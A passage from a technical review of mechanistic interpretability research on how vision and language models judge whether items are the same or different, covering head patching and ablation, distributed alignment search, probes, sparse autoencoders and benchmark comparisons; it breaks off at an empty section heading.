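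Zhang used attention to choose candidate heads and an intervention to test them. The models encode the two images separately and each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the second image's tokens must attend to the first's for the model to compare the images directly. Zhang ranked the heads by how strongly each option's tokens attended to the same shape in the first image, then blocked attention from the second image to the first in the top heads. Blocking 32 heads reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 15.2 percentage points, almost to the chance level of 25 per cent. Blocking 16 heads reduced InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy by 24.2 points. Each drop was larger than the drops from at least 19 of 20 random sets of heads in the same layers.

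Blocking attention also changes how much a head takes in overall, so Zhang ran a second test that redistributed each head's attention within the first image while keeping the total constant. This lowered performance by 15 to 32 points across the squiggles and a task of finding the same point in two views of a scene. Doing the same to random heads, or to heads that attended equally strongly to the first image, lowered it by at most 7 points. This is good evidence that the identified heads matter because of what they attend to in the first image. They may not be the only heads that make the comparison, since the search would have missed any that do so indirectly through later tokens.

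Minegishi and colleagues patched heads at a different position, the final token of the prompt, where the model is about to write "A" or "B". They replaced each head's output there with its output from a run in which the candidates were swapped. In Gemma-4-26B, most heads had a negligible effect, but two stood out. Patching head 12 in layer 28 (L28 H12) lowered the log-odds of the relational match by 1.02, which cuts the odds to about 36 per cent of their original value. Patching L12 H11 raised the log-odds. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that L28 H12 normally supports the relational match and L12 H11 the object match.

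They found a similar concentration in six other models, and in all seven the strongest relational head was in the second half of the network. One head in layer 58 of the 60-layer Gemma-4-31B had the largest effect, a fall of 11.7 in log-odds. They interpret these depths as consistent with the early object stage and late relational stage in the similarity scores.

Patching a head's output only at the final token favours late heads, because it tests only what the head adds there. A head that compares a candidate with the samples at the candidate's own tokens would have no effect in this test, however important it was. Zhang's comparison heads work at these earlier tokens, and in Qwen3-VL-8B they are spread over layers 1 to 24. The late heads in Gemma could be reading out a comparison that other heads made much earlier.

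One way to check whether a head creates a signal or passes it on is to compare the head's inputs with its outputs. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* for language models that answer questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". They made each source prompt by swapping the two numbers. In Qwen2.5-3B, patching had an effect at the first digit of each number and then, from layer 24, at the last token, where two heads accounted for most of the effect. In plots of the two main directions of variation, "yes" and "no" prompts were separate in the heads' outputs but not in the activations entering layer 24. Bhardia and colleagues infer that the two heads create the signal.

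That inference could be wrong, because two directions can miss a signal that lies along a third, and an attention head can copy a judgement already computed at another token. Researchers therefore have to check the input at every position the head reads from. Bhardia and colleagues also found the same structure in other Qwen models, but in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 they found that the relevant information appeared earlier and was spread over more components.

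### Removing the heads

To test whether the relational heads are necessary, Minegishi and colleagues set their outputs to zero and gave Gemma-4-26B 30 of the most demanding trials in both answer orders. These are the percentages of relational choices:

| Heads removed | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| L28 H12 | 86.7 | 100 |
| L28 H12, L28 H7 and L19 H2 | 50 | 100 |

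The right-hand column shows that the ablated model could still process the images, work out the relation and give an answer if it wrote out its reasoning first, so the ablation had not broken the model as a whole. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning produces the relational answer without relying on these heads, but they do not establish how.

The 50 per cent rate is harder to interpret. Minegishi and colleagues describe the choice as a competition between an object circuit and a relational one. If removing three heads had disabled the relational circuit, the object circuit should have dominated and the rate should have fallen towards zero. We would expect a rate at chance if the model could no longer turn either preference into a letter, and either answered at random or always gave the same letter. The remaining relational heads may also have happened to balance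 the object heads, but we would need separate results for the two answer orders to tell these cases apart.

The second ablation used ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Minegishi and colleagues removed the three strongest relational heads from Gemma-4-26B and Gemma-4-31B and tested the models on 66 and 80 puzzles respectively. They measured the share of correct cells because even the intact Gemma-4-26B completely solved only about 23 per cent of the puzzles. In both models, removing the relational heads reduced accuracy more than removing three random heads.

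This suggests that the heads do something useful outside the matching task. But the comparison used only three random draws per model, taken from the whole network. Two of the three relational heads in Gemma-4-26B are in layer 28 of 30, and removing heads so close to the output may do more harm to any answer. Many random sets from the same layers are a safer baseline, since the scores of single random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84 in Kadir and Sonntag's steering tests.

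### Does the head carry the relation or the answer letter?

In the patching experiment, the base and source show the same samples and differ only in the position of the relational match, which determines the correct letter. A head that only carried "the answer is B" to the output would therefore have the same effect as one that carried the result of the comparison. This is a realistic concern because Zhang notes that earlier studies have found heads in language models that produce the answer symbol in multiple-choice questions.

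A head that carries the chosen letter changes its output whenever the answer changes, so running every trial in both orders does not solve the problem. The appendices contain no control that distinguishes between the two possibilities, though several results are relevant.

- The model with three heads removed could still write the correct letter after reasoning step by step, so those heads are not needed for producing letters in general. But it could have copied the letter from its own written reasoning, which is not available when it answers directly.
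- The ARC-AGI-1 answers are grids of numbers, so a head that did nothing except choose between "A" and "B" should not have mattered there. This evidence is only as good as the random baseline.
- InternVL3-8B usually picks the object match, so a head that carried its chosen letter would usually support the object match as well. Yet patching its strongest relational head lowered the log-odds of the relational match by 0.44. That head seems to carry something other than the final answer, unless its normal effect is to counteract whatever answer the model is about to give.

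By the same reasoning, L12 H11 probably does not carry the final letter, because it supports the candidate that Gemma-4-26B almost never picks. L28 H12 is the most doubtful case, because it is close to the output and supports the answer the model gives.

Better-chosen sources could settle the matter. Suppose that the samples in the base show small-large-small, Image A repeats that pattern and Image B shows small-small-large, so the answer is "A". One source swaps the candidates, as in the original experiment. Another swaps the candidates along with their labels, so that the match comes second but is still called "A". A third keeps the swapped candidates under their usual labels and changes the samples to small-small-large, so that Image A is again the match. The predicted answers after patching are:

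| What the head carries | Candidates swapped | Candidates and labels swapped | Candidates swapped and samples changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer | "B" | "A" | "A" |
| Place of the matching image | "B" | "B" | "A" |
| Pattern in the samples | "A" | "A" | "B" |

The last row assumes that later layers compare the pattern with the candidates. If they do, patching in small-small-large should make the model choose Image B.

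*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) uses paired conditions of this kind to search for heads. In one condition, two objects exchange positions. In the other, an object's features change while its position stays the same, which should not affect heads that track only position. No equivalent test exists yet for L28 H12, so the evidence supports saying that it promotes the relational answer, but not yet that it represents the relation.

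## Isolating the attribute that is compared

Patching an object's whole activation can show that something about the object affects the verdict, but not which attribute does. For example, replacing a red square's activations with a blue square's might make the network judge it the same as the blue square beside it. The network may represent colour separately from shape, or it may give each of the 256 objects an arbitrary code, so that the codes for "red square" and "blue square" are unrelated. Patching the whole activation would produce the same verdict in either case.

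The two possibilities differ in whether a patch can copy a blue circle's colour into the network's activation for a red square without also copying the circle's shape. Such a patch must replace only part of the activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, looks for that part.

### Rotate, replace, rotate back

The simplest partial patch copies some neurons from the source and keeps the rest from the base. If h_base and h_source are the activation vectors of the two runs at the chosen place, and m is a mask of ones and zeros, the patched activation is

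h′ = m⊙h_source + (1−m)⊙h_base

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. This isolates colour only if colour has some neurons to itself. If the same neurons also carry shape, any choice of neurons will leave some of the colour behind or bring some of the shape along.

DAS avoids this by changing the coordinates before it applies the mask:

1. Multiply both activation vectors by an orthogonal matrix R, whose rows are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Each entry of Rh gives the strength of the activations along one of these directions.
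2. Take the entries that the mask selects from Rh_source and the others from Rh_base.
3. Multiply the result by the transpose Rᵀ, which undoes the rotation because RᵀR is the identity matrix.

In one line, this is

h′ = Rᵀ(m⊙Rh_source + (1−m)⊙Rh_base)

A mask of all ones gives h_source, the ordinary whole patch, and a mask of all zeros gives h_base. For the masks in between, it helps to rearrange the formula as

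h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base), with P = Rᵀ diag(m) R

Here diag(m) is the matrix with m on its diagonal, and P projects vectors onto the subspace spanned by the selected rows of R. The patch therefore takes the difference between the two activations, keeps the part that lies in the subspace and adds it to the base activation. The component of the base activation orthogonal to the subspace does not change.

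### A network that needs a 20° turn

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means "true". The network outputs 0.08 for the input [1,1], −0.52 for [1,0], −1.20 for [0,1] and −1.80 for [0,0], so it computes "x₁ and x₂" without error.

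Suppose an investigator guesses that the first neuron stores x₁ and the second stores x₂. With the base [0,1] and the source [1,1], replacing the base's x₁ with the source's turns the base into [1,1], so the answer should change from "false" to "true".

| Activations | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base [0,1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 |
| Source [1,1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | +0.08 |
| Base with the first neuron patched | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 |
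| Base with the first rotated coordinate patched | 0.60 | 1.28 | +0.08 |

Patching the first neuron gives the wrong answer because the second neuron also contains part of x₁, namely x₁ sin 20°, and the patch leaves that part at zero. Rotating the activations back by 20° gives the coordinates

y₁ = h₁ cos 20° + h₂ sin 20° = x₁

y₂ = −h₁ sin 20° + h₂ cos 20° = x₂

The base is now (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing y₁ gives (1, 1), and rotating that back to the neurons gives (0.60, 1.28), which produces the right answer. The investigator guessed the right algorithm but the wrong coordinates.

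The wrong coordinates are hard to detect. The four inputs make 16 combinations of base and source, and patching the first neuron gives the right answer in 15 of them, an IIA of 94 per cent. A patch that did nothing would score 75 per cent, because 12 of the combinations require no change of answer. Even a perfect score does not determine the exact direction. In this network, patching y₁ gives the right answer for all 16 combinations when the coordinates are rotated by any angle from about 14° to 23°.

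### Learning the rotation and the mask

In a real network, nobody knows the angle in advance. DAS finds the rotation by gradient descent, using the hypothesised algorithm to supply the correct answers. For each pair of base and source, it runs the network with the patch in place and computes the probability that the network gives to aᵢ, the answer the algorithm predicts. With a penalty on the size of the mask, the loss is

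L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | h′ᵢ) + λ Σⱼ mⱼ

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the patched network assigns high probability to the predicted answers. Training updates only the rotation and the mask. The network's weights stay frozen because gradient descent could otherwise change them so that patching produces the predicted answers.

In the original DAS, the investigator fixes the number of coordinates to replace. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) points out that this requires searching over subspace sizes by hand, whereas a later version, Boundless DAS, learns the size. Lepori and colleagues instead learn a mask with a separate entry for every coordinate. Since R can place any direction in any position, the mask mainly determines how many directions the patch replaces.

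Gradient descent cannot adjust a mask of strict zeros and ones, because a tiny change in a parameter would usually leave every entry the same. Lepori and colleagues therefore start with a soft mask,

mⱼ = σ(θⱼ/T), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and lower the temperature T exponentially during training. An entry with θⱼ = 0.1 is 0.52 at a temperature of 1, 0.73 at 0.1 and practically 1 at 0.005, the final temperature they use. An entry with θⱼ = −0.1 moves towards zero in the same way. At test time they round every entry to 0 or 1.

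The penalty term keeps the subspace small. Without it, directions that make no difference to the answer could stay in the mask without raising the loss, and the learned "colour" subspace might contain much besides colour. Lepori and colleagues use an L0 penalty, which depends on how many coordinates the mask selects, with weight λ = 0.001. They train for 20 epochs at each layer, with a learning rate of 0.001 for the rotation and 0.01 for the mask.

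### Colour and shape in vision transformers

Lepori and colleagues used this method in 2024 to test whether their fine-tuned ViTs store colour separately from shape. At every layer, they trained one patch to transfer colour and another to transfer shape, using 2,000 pairs of base and source images in each data split. Each token's activations have 768 dimensions, so a rotation of them has 294,528 free parameters. With that many parameters, a high score on the training pairs would be weak evidence, so the evidence comes from patches on test images.

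In their main models, each object covers four image patches. They trained a single rotation and mask for all four tokens and shuffled the source object's tokens before each transfer, so information from a circle's bottom-left corner might go into a square's top-right corner. During testing they matched the corners. Shuffling makes the task much harder, especially for shape, because one corner of an object need not reveal its overall shape, while any part of a blue object is blue. A shuffled transfer of shape can work reliably only if attention within the object has already spread the shape to all four tokens.

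In the CLIP model, the transfers succeeded in the early layers for both attributes, in both the discrimination task and RMTS. When the base objects differ only in colour, a successful patch carries the new colour without the source object's shape, which would be impossible if the network had one arbitrary code per object. Lepori and colleagues describe the two subspaces as independent, but they learned each one separately, so nothing forced the two to be at right angles or to have no direction in common. A stricter test would patch colour from one source and shape from another into the same object.

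From layer 5 onwards, accuracy was at or below chance. A patch with no effect scores zero on the discrimination pairs, so a score below chance suggests that the object's tokens no longer have much effect on the model's judgement, though they may still contain the colour. The drop comes at about the same depth as the peak in attention between the compared objects. By then, other tokens may have received the colour or the result of the comparison.

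As a control, Lepori and colleagues took the source activations from the wrong object. For example, if the base needed blue and the source showed a blue circle and a green triangle, they patched in the triangle's colour. Such a patch can still turn "same" into "different", because any new colour creates a mismatch, but it should not turn "different" into "same". The control never did better than chance. This indicates that each object's tokens carry that object's colour and shape, and that the successful transfers did not depend on information spread over the whole image.

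The other pretrained models did not all store attributes this way, even when they were accurate:

| Pretraining | Discrimination accuracy | Separation of colour and shape |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3% | Strong in early layers |
| DINOv2 | 99.5% | Strong |
| MAE | 98.0% | Weaker |
| ImageNet | 97.5% | Weaker |
| DINO | 95.6% | Weaker |
| None | 80.5% | Weaker |

MAE, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images, was almost as accurate as CLIP, so it must compare the objects somehow. But the three-step algorithm describes MAE less well than it describes CLIP.

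Lepori and colleagues also fine-tuned these models on data in which each shape came in only two colours. Models with more separable attributes were more accurate on new combinations, and on new shapes and colours. This is weak evidence that separate storage helps a network generalise, because there were only six models. The patches for this analysis were also trained on some of the combinations that the models had not seen. Lepori and colleagues concede that this makes the correlation with accuracy on new combinations less surprising. Separate storage is also not enough by itself, since DINOv2 has it and still fell to chance on photorealistic images.

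Lepori and colleagues used about 250 GPU-hours to run DAS over the layers, compared with 200 to fine-tune the models. For a small network, Geiger and colleagues needed only 502 seconds on a single GPU to fit one layer. They estimate that trying every set of 16 neurons out of 32 would have taken 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 19 years, and that search would still have missed any subspace not aligned with individual neurons.

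### Other ways to propose a subspace

DAS uses the network's similarity judgements to choose the subspace. Several methods that need less compute find candidate subspaces from the activations alone, and the investigator then tests these candidates with the same formula for h′.

**Difference of means** needs activations with labels. The investigator averages the activations of the blue objects, averages those of the red objects and subtracts:

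v = μ_blue − μ_red

The direction v gives the projection P = vvᵀ/(vᵀv). A single difference separates only two values, but an investigator can extend the method to 16 colours by subtracting the overall mean from each colour's mean. If the colours are equally common, the 16 resulting vectors sum to zero, so they span at most 15 dimensions. A few extreme activations can distort a mean, so *SwordBench* (2026), which compares such methods on image representations, includes a version that uses medians.

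**Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds the directions along which activations vary most. It needs no labels, but colour may account for little of the variation. The investigator can target colour more specifically by applying PCA to the differences within pairs that differ only in colour. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a version that multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random. The random signs matter because PCA normally begins by subtracting the average, which would remove the direction the investigator wants if every difference ran from red to blue. According to the same paper, this method and the difference of means are limited to binary labels.

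A probe direction, the weight vector of a linear classifier, separates the labels well but can be a poor direction to patch. Suppose one neuron's activation is c + b and another's is b, where c is 0 for red and 1 for blue, and b is a brightness unrelated to colour. The best probe subtracts the second neuron from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Patching along it from a blue object into a red one adds ½ to the first neuron and subtracts ½ from the second. A later layer that also subtracts the second neuron from the first receives the full change in colour, but a layer that uses only the first neuron receives half of it. Patching along the difference of means, (1, 0), transfers the full colour change to the first neuron but also transfers the source's brightness.

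*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives a general account of such gaps between the effect a probe implies and the effect of an intervention. Under its assumptions, the gap splits exactly into several terms. One reflects the difference between the activation pattern associated with the probe and the intervention's average edit. Another is the covariance between the edit and the network's sensitivity to it, which could be large for match judgements because the effect of an edit towards blue depends on the other object's colour.

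**Sparse autoencoders (SAEs)** are networks that learn to reconstruct activations from many features, each with its own direction and only a few active at once. Training an SAE takes many activations but no labels, and the investigator still has to find out which features correspond to colour.

### Scores from intervention benchmarks

The closest large comparison is *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which scored several methods on language models by IIA, using held-out data. For neurons, principal components and SAE features, it learned a mask that selects the entries to patch. These methods therefore use the hypothesised algorithm to select features, but only DAS also uses it to construct them.

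One task, RAVEL, is similar to separating colour from shape. It asks about the continent, country or language of a city, and a good patch changes one of these attributes without changing the others. In a multiple-choice task, the variables are the position of the correct answer and its letter. In two-digit addition, the variable is the carried 1. Each cell below gives the average IIA over layers in per cent, followed by the best layer in brackets. The addition results are for Llama-3.1 8B and the others are for Gemma-2 2B.

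| Method | Continent | Country | Answer position | Answer letter | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 52 (81) | 57 (96) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 35 (45) |

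In the bottom row, a whole patch averages about 50 per cent on RAVEL because half the trials should change the model's answer and half should not, and it cannot do both. But it scores 100 per cent for the answer letter at its best layer, where it can copy the source's finished answer.

DAS has the best average on every variable in the benchmark except the carried 1 in Gemma-2, where Mueller and colleagues judge that all the methods perform at chance. SAE features have a lower average than plain neurons in every comparison. *AxBench* (2025) likewise found that simple baselines beat SAEs at steering language models, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims that SAEs can outperform those baselines.

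PCA does especially badly on the multiple-choice task, which has only 110 training examples. Mueller and colleagues suspect that this is too few to estimate the components well. Their results on a second multiple-choice task, with 2,251 training examples, support this. For the answer letter in Gemma-2, PCA trails the mask over neurons by 27 points on the small task and by 4 points on the larger one. DAS averages 95 per cent on the small task, so it can work with few examples when the variable is easy to find.

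Newer methods have come closer to DAS or overtaken it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of DAS that add non-linear functions during training. On RAVEL, the simpler one raised the average for Llama-3.1 by 9 to 12 points, but it did not improve the result for the carried 1. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model does not contain. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that learns local regions of activation space without labels and then selects among them with a mask. It consistently beat the other unsupervised methods on RAVEL and multiple choice, and was often competitive with supervised ones. A rotation is not always necessary. On the symbolic version of RMTS, *PLOT* (2026) reports a test IIA of 99.3 per cent for a method that matches neurons to variables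 without a rotation, compared with 99.7 per cent for DAS.

Even DAS sometimes fails to locate a feature. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carried digit in two versions of a language model, using Boundless DAS with 1,024 training pairs. On 64 held-out pairs, the patches produced the predicted answer for one pair in one version and eight in the other (1.6 and 12.5 per cent). The models may not store the carry in a linear subspace, or the search may have covered the wrong places or used too few training pairs.

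High DAS scores also need careful interpretation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) re-examines CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of linguistic tasks, and finds that DAS typically scored 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as patching the whole activation. A partial patch can have a larger effect than a whole patch because it can leave out components that counteract the effect. CausalGym also measures selectivity, which is the task score minus the score on a control task with arbitrary labels. DAS typically had higher selectivity than whole patches only in the two smallest of nine models.

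### Choosing a method

None of these benchmarks scores the methods on match judgements, and MIB does not include the difference of means. Investigators can therefore use MIB's ranking to choose which methods to try, but they have to test the subspaces on their own held-out pairs to find out which one works.

Synthetic images need no separate labelling because the experimenter chose every colour and shape. The mean activations for the 16 colours are a good starting point, since they take minutes to compute and don't depend on the network's judgements. If patching the resulting subspace changes the judgement as predicted, the effect cannot be explained by a search for whatever changes judgements. If patching fails, the network may still encode colour in a form that the means do not capture, and DAS is the natural next step. DAS needs a hypothesised algorithm, pairs with predicted answers and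 access to the network's gradients. A few thousand pairs were enough for the ViTs.

Natural images rarely come with such labels. If an investigator can edit them, for instance by recolouring one object, PCA on the differences between the original and edited images takes little compute. With many unlabelled images and only a few such pairs, it makes more sense to learn principal components or an SAE from the unlabelled images and use the pairs to select among the features. SAEs are easier to obtain for language models, since Mueller and colleagues could use published ones for Gemma and Llama, though they report no SAE results for Qwen-2.5. For a newly fine-tuned ViT, the investigator would probably have to train an SAE from scratch, and the results so far give little reason to do that before trying a mask over plain neurons.

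Candidate subspaces can be compared fairly only if they are the same size, because patching a larger subspace is closer to patching the whole activation. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) follows this rule when it compares a new method with DAS, and adds a random subspace of the same size as a lower baseline. At the one site where it repeats the training three times, the scores vary by ±0.9 points, so a lead of about one point in a single run is not a reason to prefer one method.

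## Testing for a feature that means "same" or "different"

After a network compares two objects, it may store the result as a relation feature. But other subspaces can look like relation features. Suppose information about a red object and a blue object has reached the same token. The token may hold the result "different", or it may hold "red" and "blue" for a later layer to compare. If an investigator replaces the token with one from an image of two green objects, the answer should change to "same" in either case, because the new token holds either the result "same" or two matching colours. A DAS search for the result could therefore score 100 per cent on a network that stores only the colours.

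To find out whether the token holds the two colours or only the verdict, the investigator can try to transfer one colour alone. Suppose the base shows red on the left and blue on the right, and the source shows blue on the left and green on the right. The answer to both is "different". If the token holds the colours, patching only the left one gives two blues, and the answer should become "same". If the token holds only the verdict, it stores the same value for the base and the source, so patching any part of it should leave the answer at "different".

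### An equality that does not split into items

Geiger and colleagues ran this check on their networks for the symbolic version of RMTS, (w = x) = (y = z). They first used DAS to learn a rotation that picks out a subspace of the first layer that transfers the left-hand equality. They then froze that rotation and learned a second one inside the subspace, to test whether half of the subspace's dimensions could transfer the identity of w alone. They repeated the procedure on a language model that judges whether one sentence entails another. The table gives the IIA, in per cent, for a 32-unit equality network and for the entailment model.

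| What the patch should transfer | Equality | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| The relation between two items | 99 | 100 |
| One item, searching the whole layer | 49 | 96 |
| One item, searching only the relation's subspace | 51 | 98 |

In the equality network, no patch transferred w better than chance, so the subspace seems to hold the outcome of comparing w with x, not the two items. Each score is the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs used to learn the rotations. Overfitting is still unlikely to explain the 99 per cent score, because a rotation of 32 coordinates has only 496 free parameters and the training set had 640,000 pairs.

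Each equality also takes up few dimensions and is hard to isolate after the first layer. In the first layer of the 16-unit network, one rotated coordinate per equality gave an IIA of 88 per cent, two gave 97 and eight gave 100. The best score fell to 57 per cent in the second layer and 50 in the third. By then the network has probably merged the two equalities into its final answer, so a patch can no longer change one without changing the other.

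Without a rotation, the result would have looked negative, because patching the best groups of neurons found by direct search gave an IIA of only 60 per cent for the two equalities. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) therefore treats the network as implementing the same-different algorithm only if we allow a translation out of the neurons' own coordinates.

The decomposition test does not show that the subspace holds a simple yes or no, because the subspace could instead hold the differences between the two items' coordinates, which are all zero for a match. Patching those differences would transfer the equality perfectly without transferring w, even though they also encode how far apart the items are. The second search also covered only linear subspaces of half the original size. Still, the two results together support a relation feature, at least in a small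 network with one layer devoted to it.

### A relation made of two words

The entailment model is BERT, fine-tuned on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. A sentence about someone in a taxi entails the same sentence about someone in a car, because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction, so "not playing sitars" does not entail "not playing instruments", because the people may be playing other instruments. The hypothesised algorithm checks whether the first word entails the second and reverses the result if the sentences are negated.

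In layer 9 of BERT, 64 dimensions of the CLS token were enough to transfer the entailment relation perfectly, and half of those dimensions could transfer a single word with an IIA of 97 per cent. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the 64 dimensions hold a "data structure" containing two word identities, which later layers still have to compare. On this reading, the perfect score doesn't show that BERT stores the relation itself, as the equality network does.

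The choice of source words weakens this conclusion. Geiger and colleagues patched in words that are more general or more specific than the base's other word, which are the only words with a definite entailment relation to it. They took each one from a new word pair. A general word such as "vehicle" is likely to be the more general member of its own pair too, so the source's relation would usually match the predicted one, and a subspace that held only the relation could also pass the test. The equality task does not have this problem, because whether w matches x in the source has no bearing on whether it matches x in the base. Scoring only the sources whose own relation contradicts the prediction would show whether BERT stores the words separately.

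### Colours and shapes that no object has

A relation should also apply to new items. Lepori and colleagues tested this in 2024 by inserting made-up vectors into the colour or shape subspaces of their ViTs, which they had found with DAS. They changed both objects at once. To turn "different" into "same", they started from two objects that differed only in colour, for example, and gave both the same made-up colour. To turn "same" into "different", they gave the two objects different made-up values. They made the vectors in four ways:

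- adding the subspace values of two real objects
- averaging the values of two real objects
- sampling each dimension separately from a normal distribution fitted to real values
- sampling each dimension from a standard normal distribution, ignoring the real values

In the CLIP model trained on the discrimination task, sums worked best and averages worked somewhat. Vectors sampled from the fitted distributions had limited success, and purely random vectors had none. All the methods did best in layers 2 and 3, near the end of the perceptual stage. The other pretrained models gave largely similar results.

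The advantage of sums over averages may be geometric. If the values of random objects are independent and have covariance Σ, the difference between two of them has covariance 2Σ. The difference between two sums has covariance 4Σ, and the difference between two averages has covariance Σ. Two sums are typically about 1.4 times as far apart as two real values, and two averages about 0.7 times as far apart. If the network compares objects by distance, it should distinguish two sums more easily.

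The sampled vectors seem to have done worse than averages because the network's comparison depends on correlations between dimensions. Sums and averages preserve these correlations, but sampling each dimension separately destroys them. Distance cannot explain the result, since the sampled vectors are typically as far apart as real values.

In the main model, Lepori and colleagues also put the same sampled vector into all four image patches of an object, whereas sums and averages kept a separate value for each patch. This could have hurt the sampled shapes in particular. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a CLIP model in which each object fits in one patch gave broadly similar results.

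The experiment suggests that the network's comparison is abstract, but only to a limited degree. The network can compare mixed vectors that belong to no memorised object, so it does more than look up memorised objects, but it cannot compare arbitrary vectors. The results do not show that it stores a verdict of "same" or "different", because Lepori and colleagues inserted the vectors before the comparison. A network that turned its comparison directly into an output would also pass the test.

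### Writing "same" into a pair

RMTS allows a direct test of whether a model represents each pair as "same" or "different". At every layer of the fine-tuned models, Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe to read from a pair's tokens whether its two objects matched. The probe's weights gave one direction for "same" and another for "different". To make the model treat a matching pair as mismatched, they added the "different" direction to the pair's tokens and checked whether the model's answer for the whole image changed accordingly.

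In CLIP, the probe's accuracy neared its maximum at about layer 5 and stayed high in all later layers. This alone suggests that the tokens hold the result of a comparison, because no linear score can detect a match from two separately stored items. At layer 5, adding the probe's direction for the opposite verdict reliably flipped the model's judgement of a pair. As a control, Lepori and colleagues added the direction for the verdict a pair already had, such as "same" for a matching pair. This had little effect, so the flips were not just a result of disturbing the tokens.

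One fixed addition worked for pairs with many different colours and shapes, and that is hard to explain if the tokens hold only attributes. Suppose they hold the colours x and y, which the network later compares. Adding fixed vectors p and q produces a match only if

x + p = y + q, or x − y = q − p

The same p and q might make red and blue match, but they would not also make red and green match. They could, however, make every matching pair differ by pushing its two colours apart. Changes from "different" to "same" are therefore better evidence of a relation feature than changes from "same" to "different".

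The intervention also worked in DINOv2 and in the CLIP model with larger image patches. It worked much less well in the models pretrained with MAE, ImageNet and DINO, although they scored 93.4, 89.3 and 87.7 per cent on RMTS. Halving or doubling the added vectors did not help much in DINO and ImageNet, the two models where Lepori and colleagues tried it. They conclude that these networks do not have one representation of "same" and one of "different" that apply whatever the objects look like. The networks might store verdicts non-linearly, or in a form that depends on the objects. So a model can solve RMTS fairly well, and pass the test with made-up vectors, without having a verdict feature that an investigator can control by adding one vector.

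A direction that flips the verdict might still play no part in the network's normal computation. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a transformation slightly more flexible than a rotation to find a two-dimensional subspace in the language model Llama-3.1 8B that seemed to hold the carried 1 in addition. One direction in it separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and another changed the answer by ten. The patch connected these two directions, which were apparently not connected in the model's normal computation. Removing the subspace lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent.

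Sutter and colleagues speculate that a probe's direction could mislead in a similar way if it happened to steer an unrelated output. This seems less likely for the directions in CLIP, which flip the judgement they are supposed to represent, in the layer where the probe first decodes it well. Removing them at layer 5 and measuring the loss of accuracy on RMTS would test whether the model needs them. A large loss would strengthen the case for a verdict feature, but a small one would be harder to interpret because networks can compensate for missing components.

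### Readable information that is no longer used

After layer 5 in CLIP, the probe still accurately identifies whether each pair is the same or different, but adding its directions no longer reliably changes the model's answer. By then, the model has probably already used this information and moved the result elsewhere, so the copy left in the object tokens can still be decoded but no longer affects the answer. This is consistent with the shift of attention towards background tokens in the later layers.

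However, the failed intervention is not proof. For example, an added vector may become too small to matter if the activations grow from layer to layer. Completely replacing the pair's tokens would be a stronger test, because it would transfer the verdict whatever its size or direction. If that also failed, the later layers could hardly depend on those tokens.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, ran complete replacements of this kind in a ViT that counts black squares and rectangles. In the last layers, linear probes on the objects' tokens decoded the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching those tokens did not change the answer. As in RMTS, the information was still present after the model had stopped using it.

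The order was reversed for the CLS token. Its probe accuracy passed 90 per cent by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the last ones. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the other tokens were still writing information about the count into it, which would dilute the effect of an earlier patch. A patch can therefore fail because the network no longer uses the information or because it is still writing it.

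Tokens can also affect the answer even when a probe reads little from them. In one test, the source image showed a square and a rectangle, and the base image showed only the square. Patching the square's token in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the square was in both images. Probes read the count poorly from such tokens, and patching them also transferred it imprecisely. In one case with three objects in the source, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. The tokens seem to carry a rough signal about the other objects, which the model refines later. These results come from a single model and 20 pairs of images, but they are a reason not to choose a layer for an intervention by probe accuracy alone.

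Probe accuracy is an equally poor guide to directions within a layer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while reading different directions, so accuracy does not show which direction the model uses, if any. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a mismatch between accuracy and causal effect in Qwen3-VL-8B. A probe along the direction with the strongest causal effect at layer 8 told two kinds of reasoning task apart with only 54 per cent accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5 per cent.

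### Whether two image patches belong to one object

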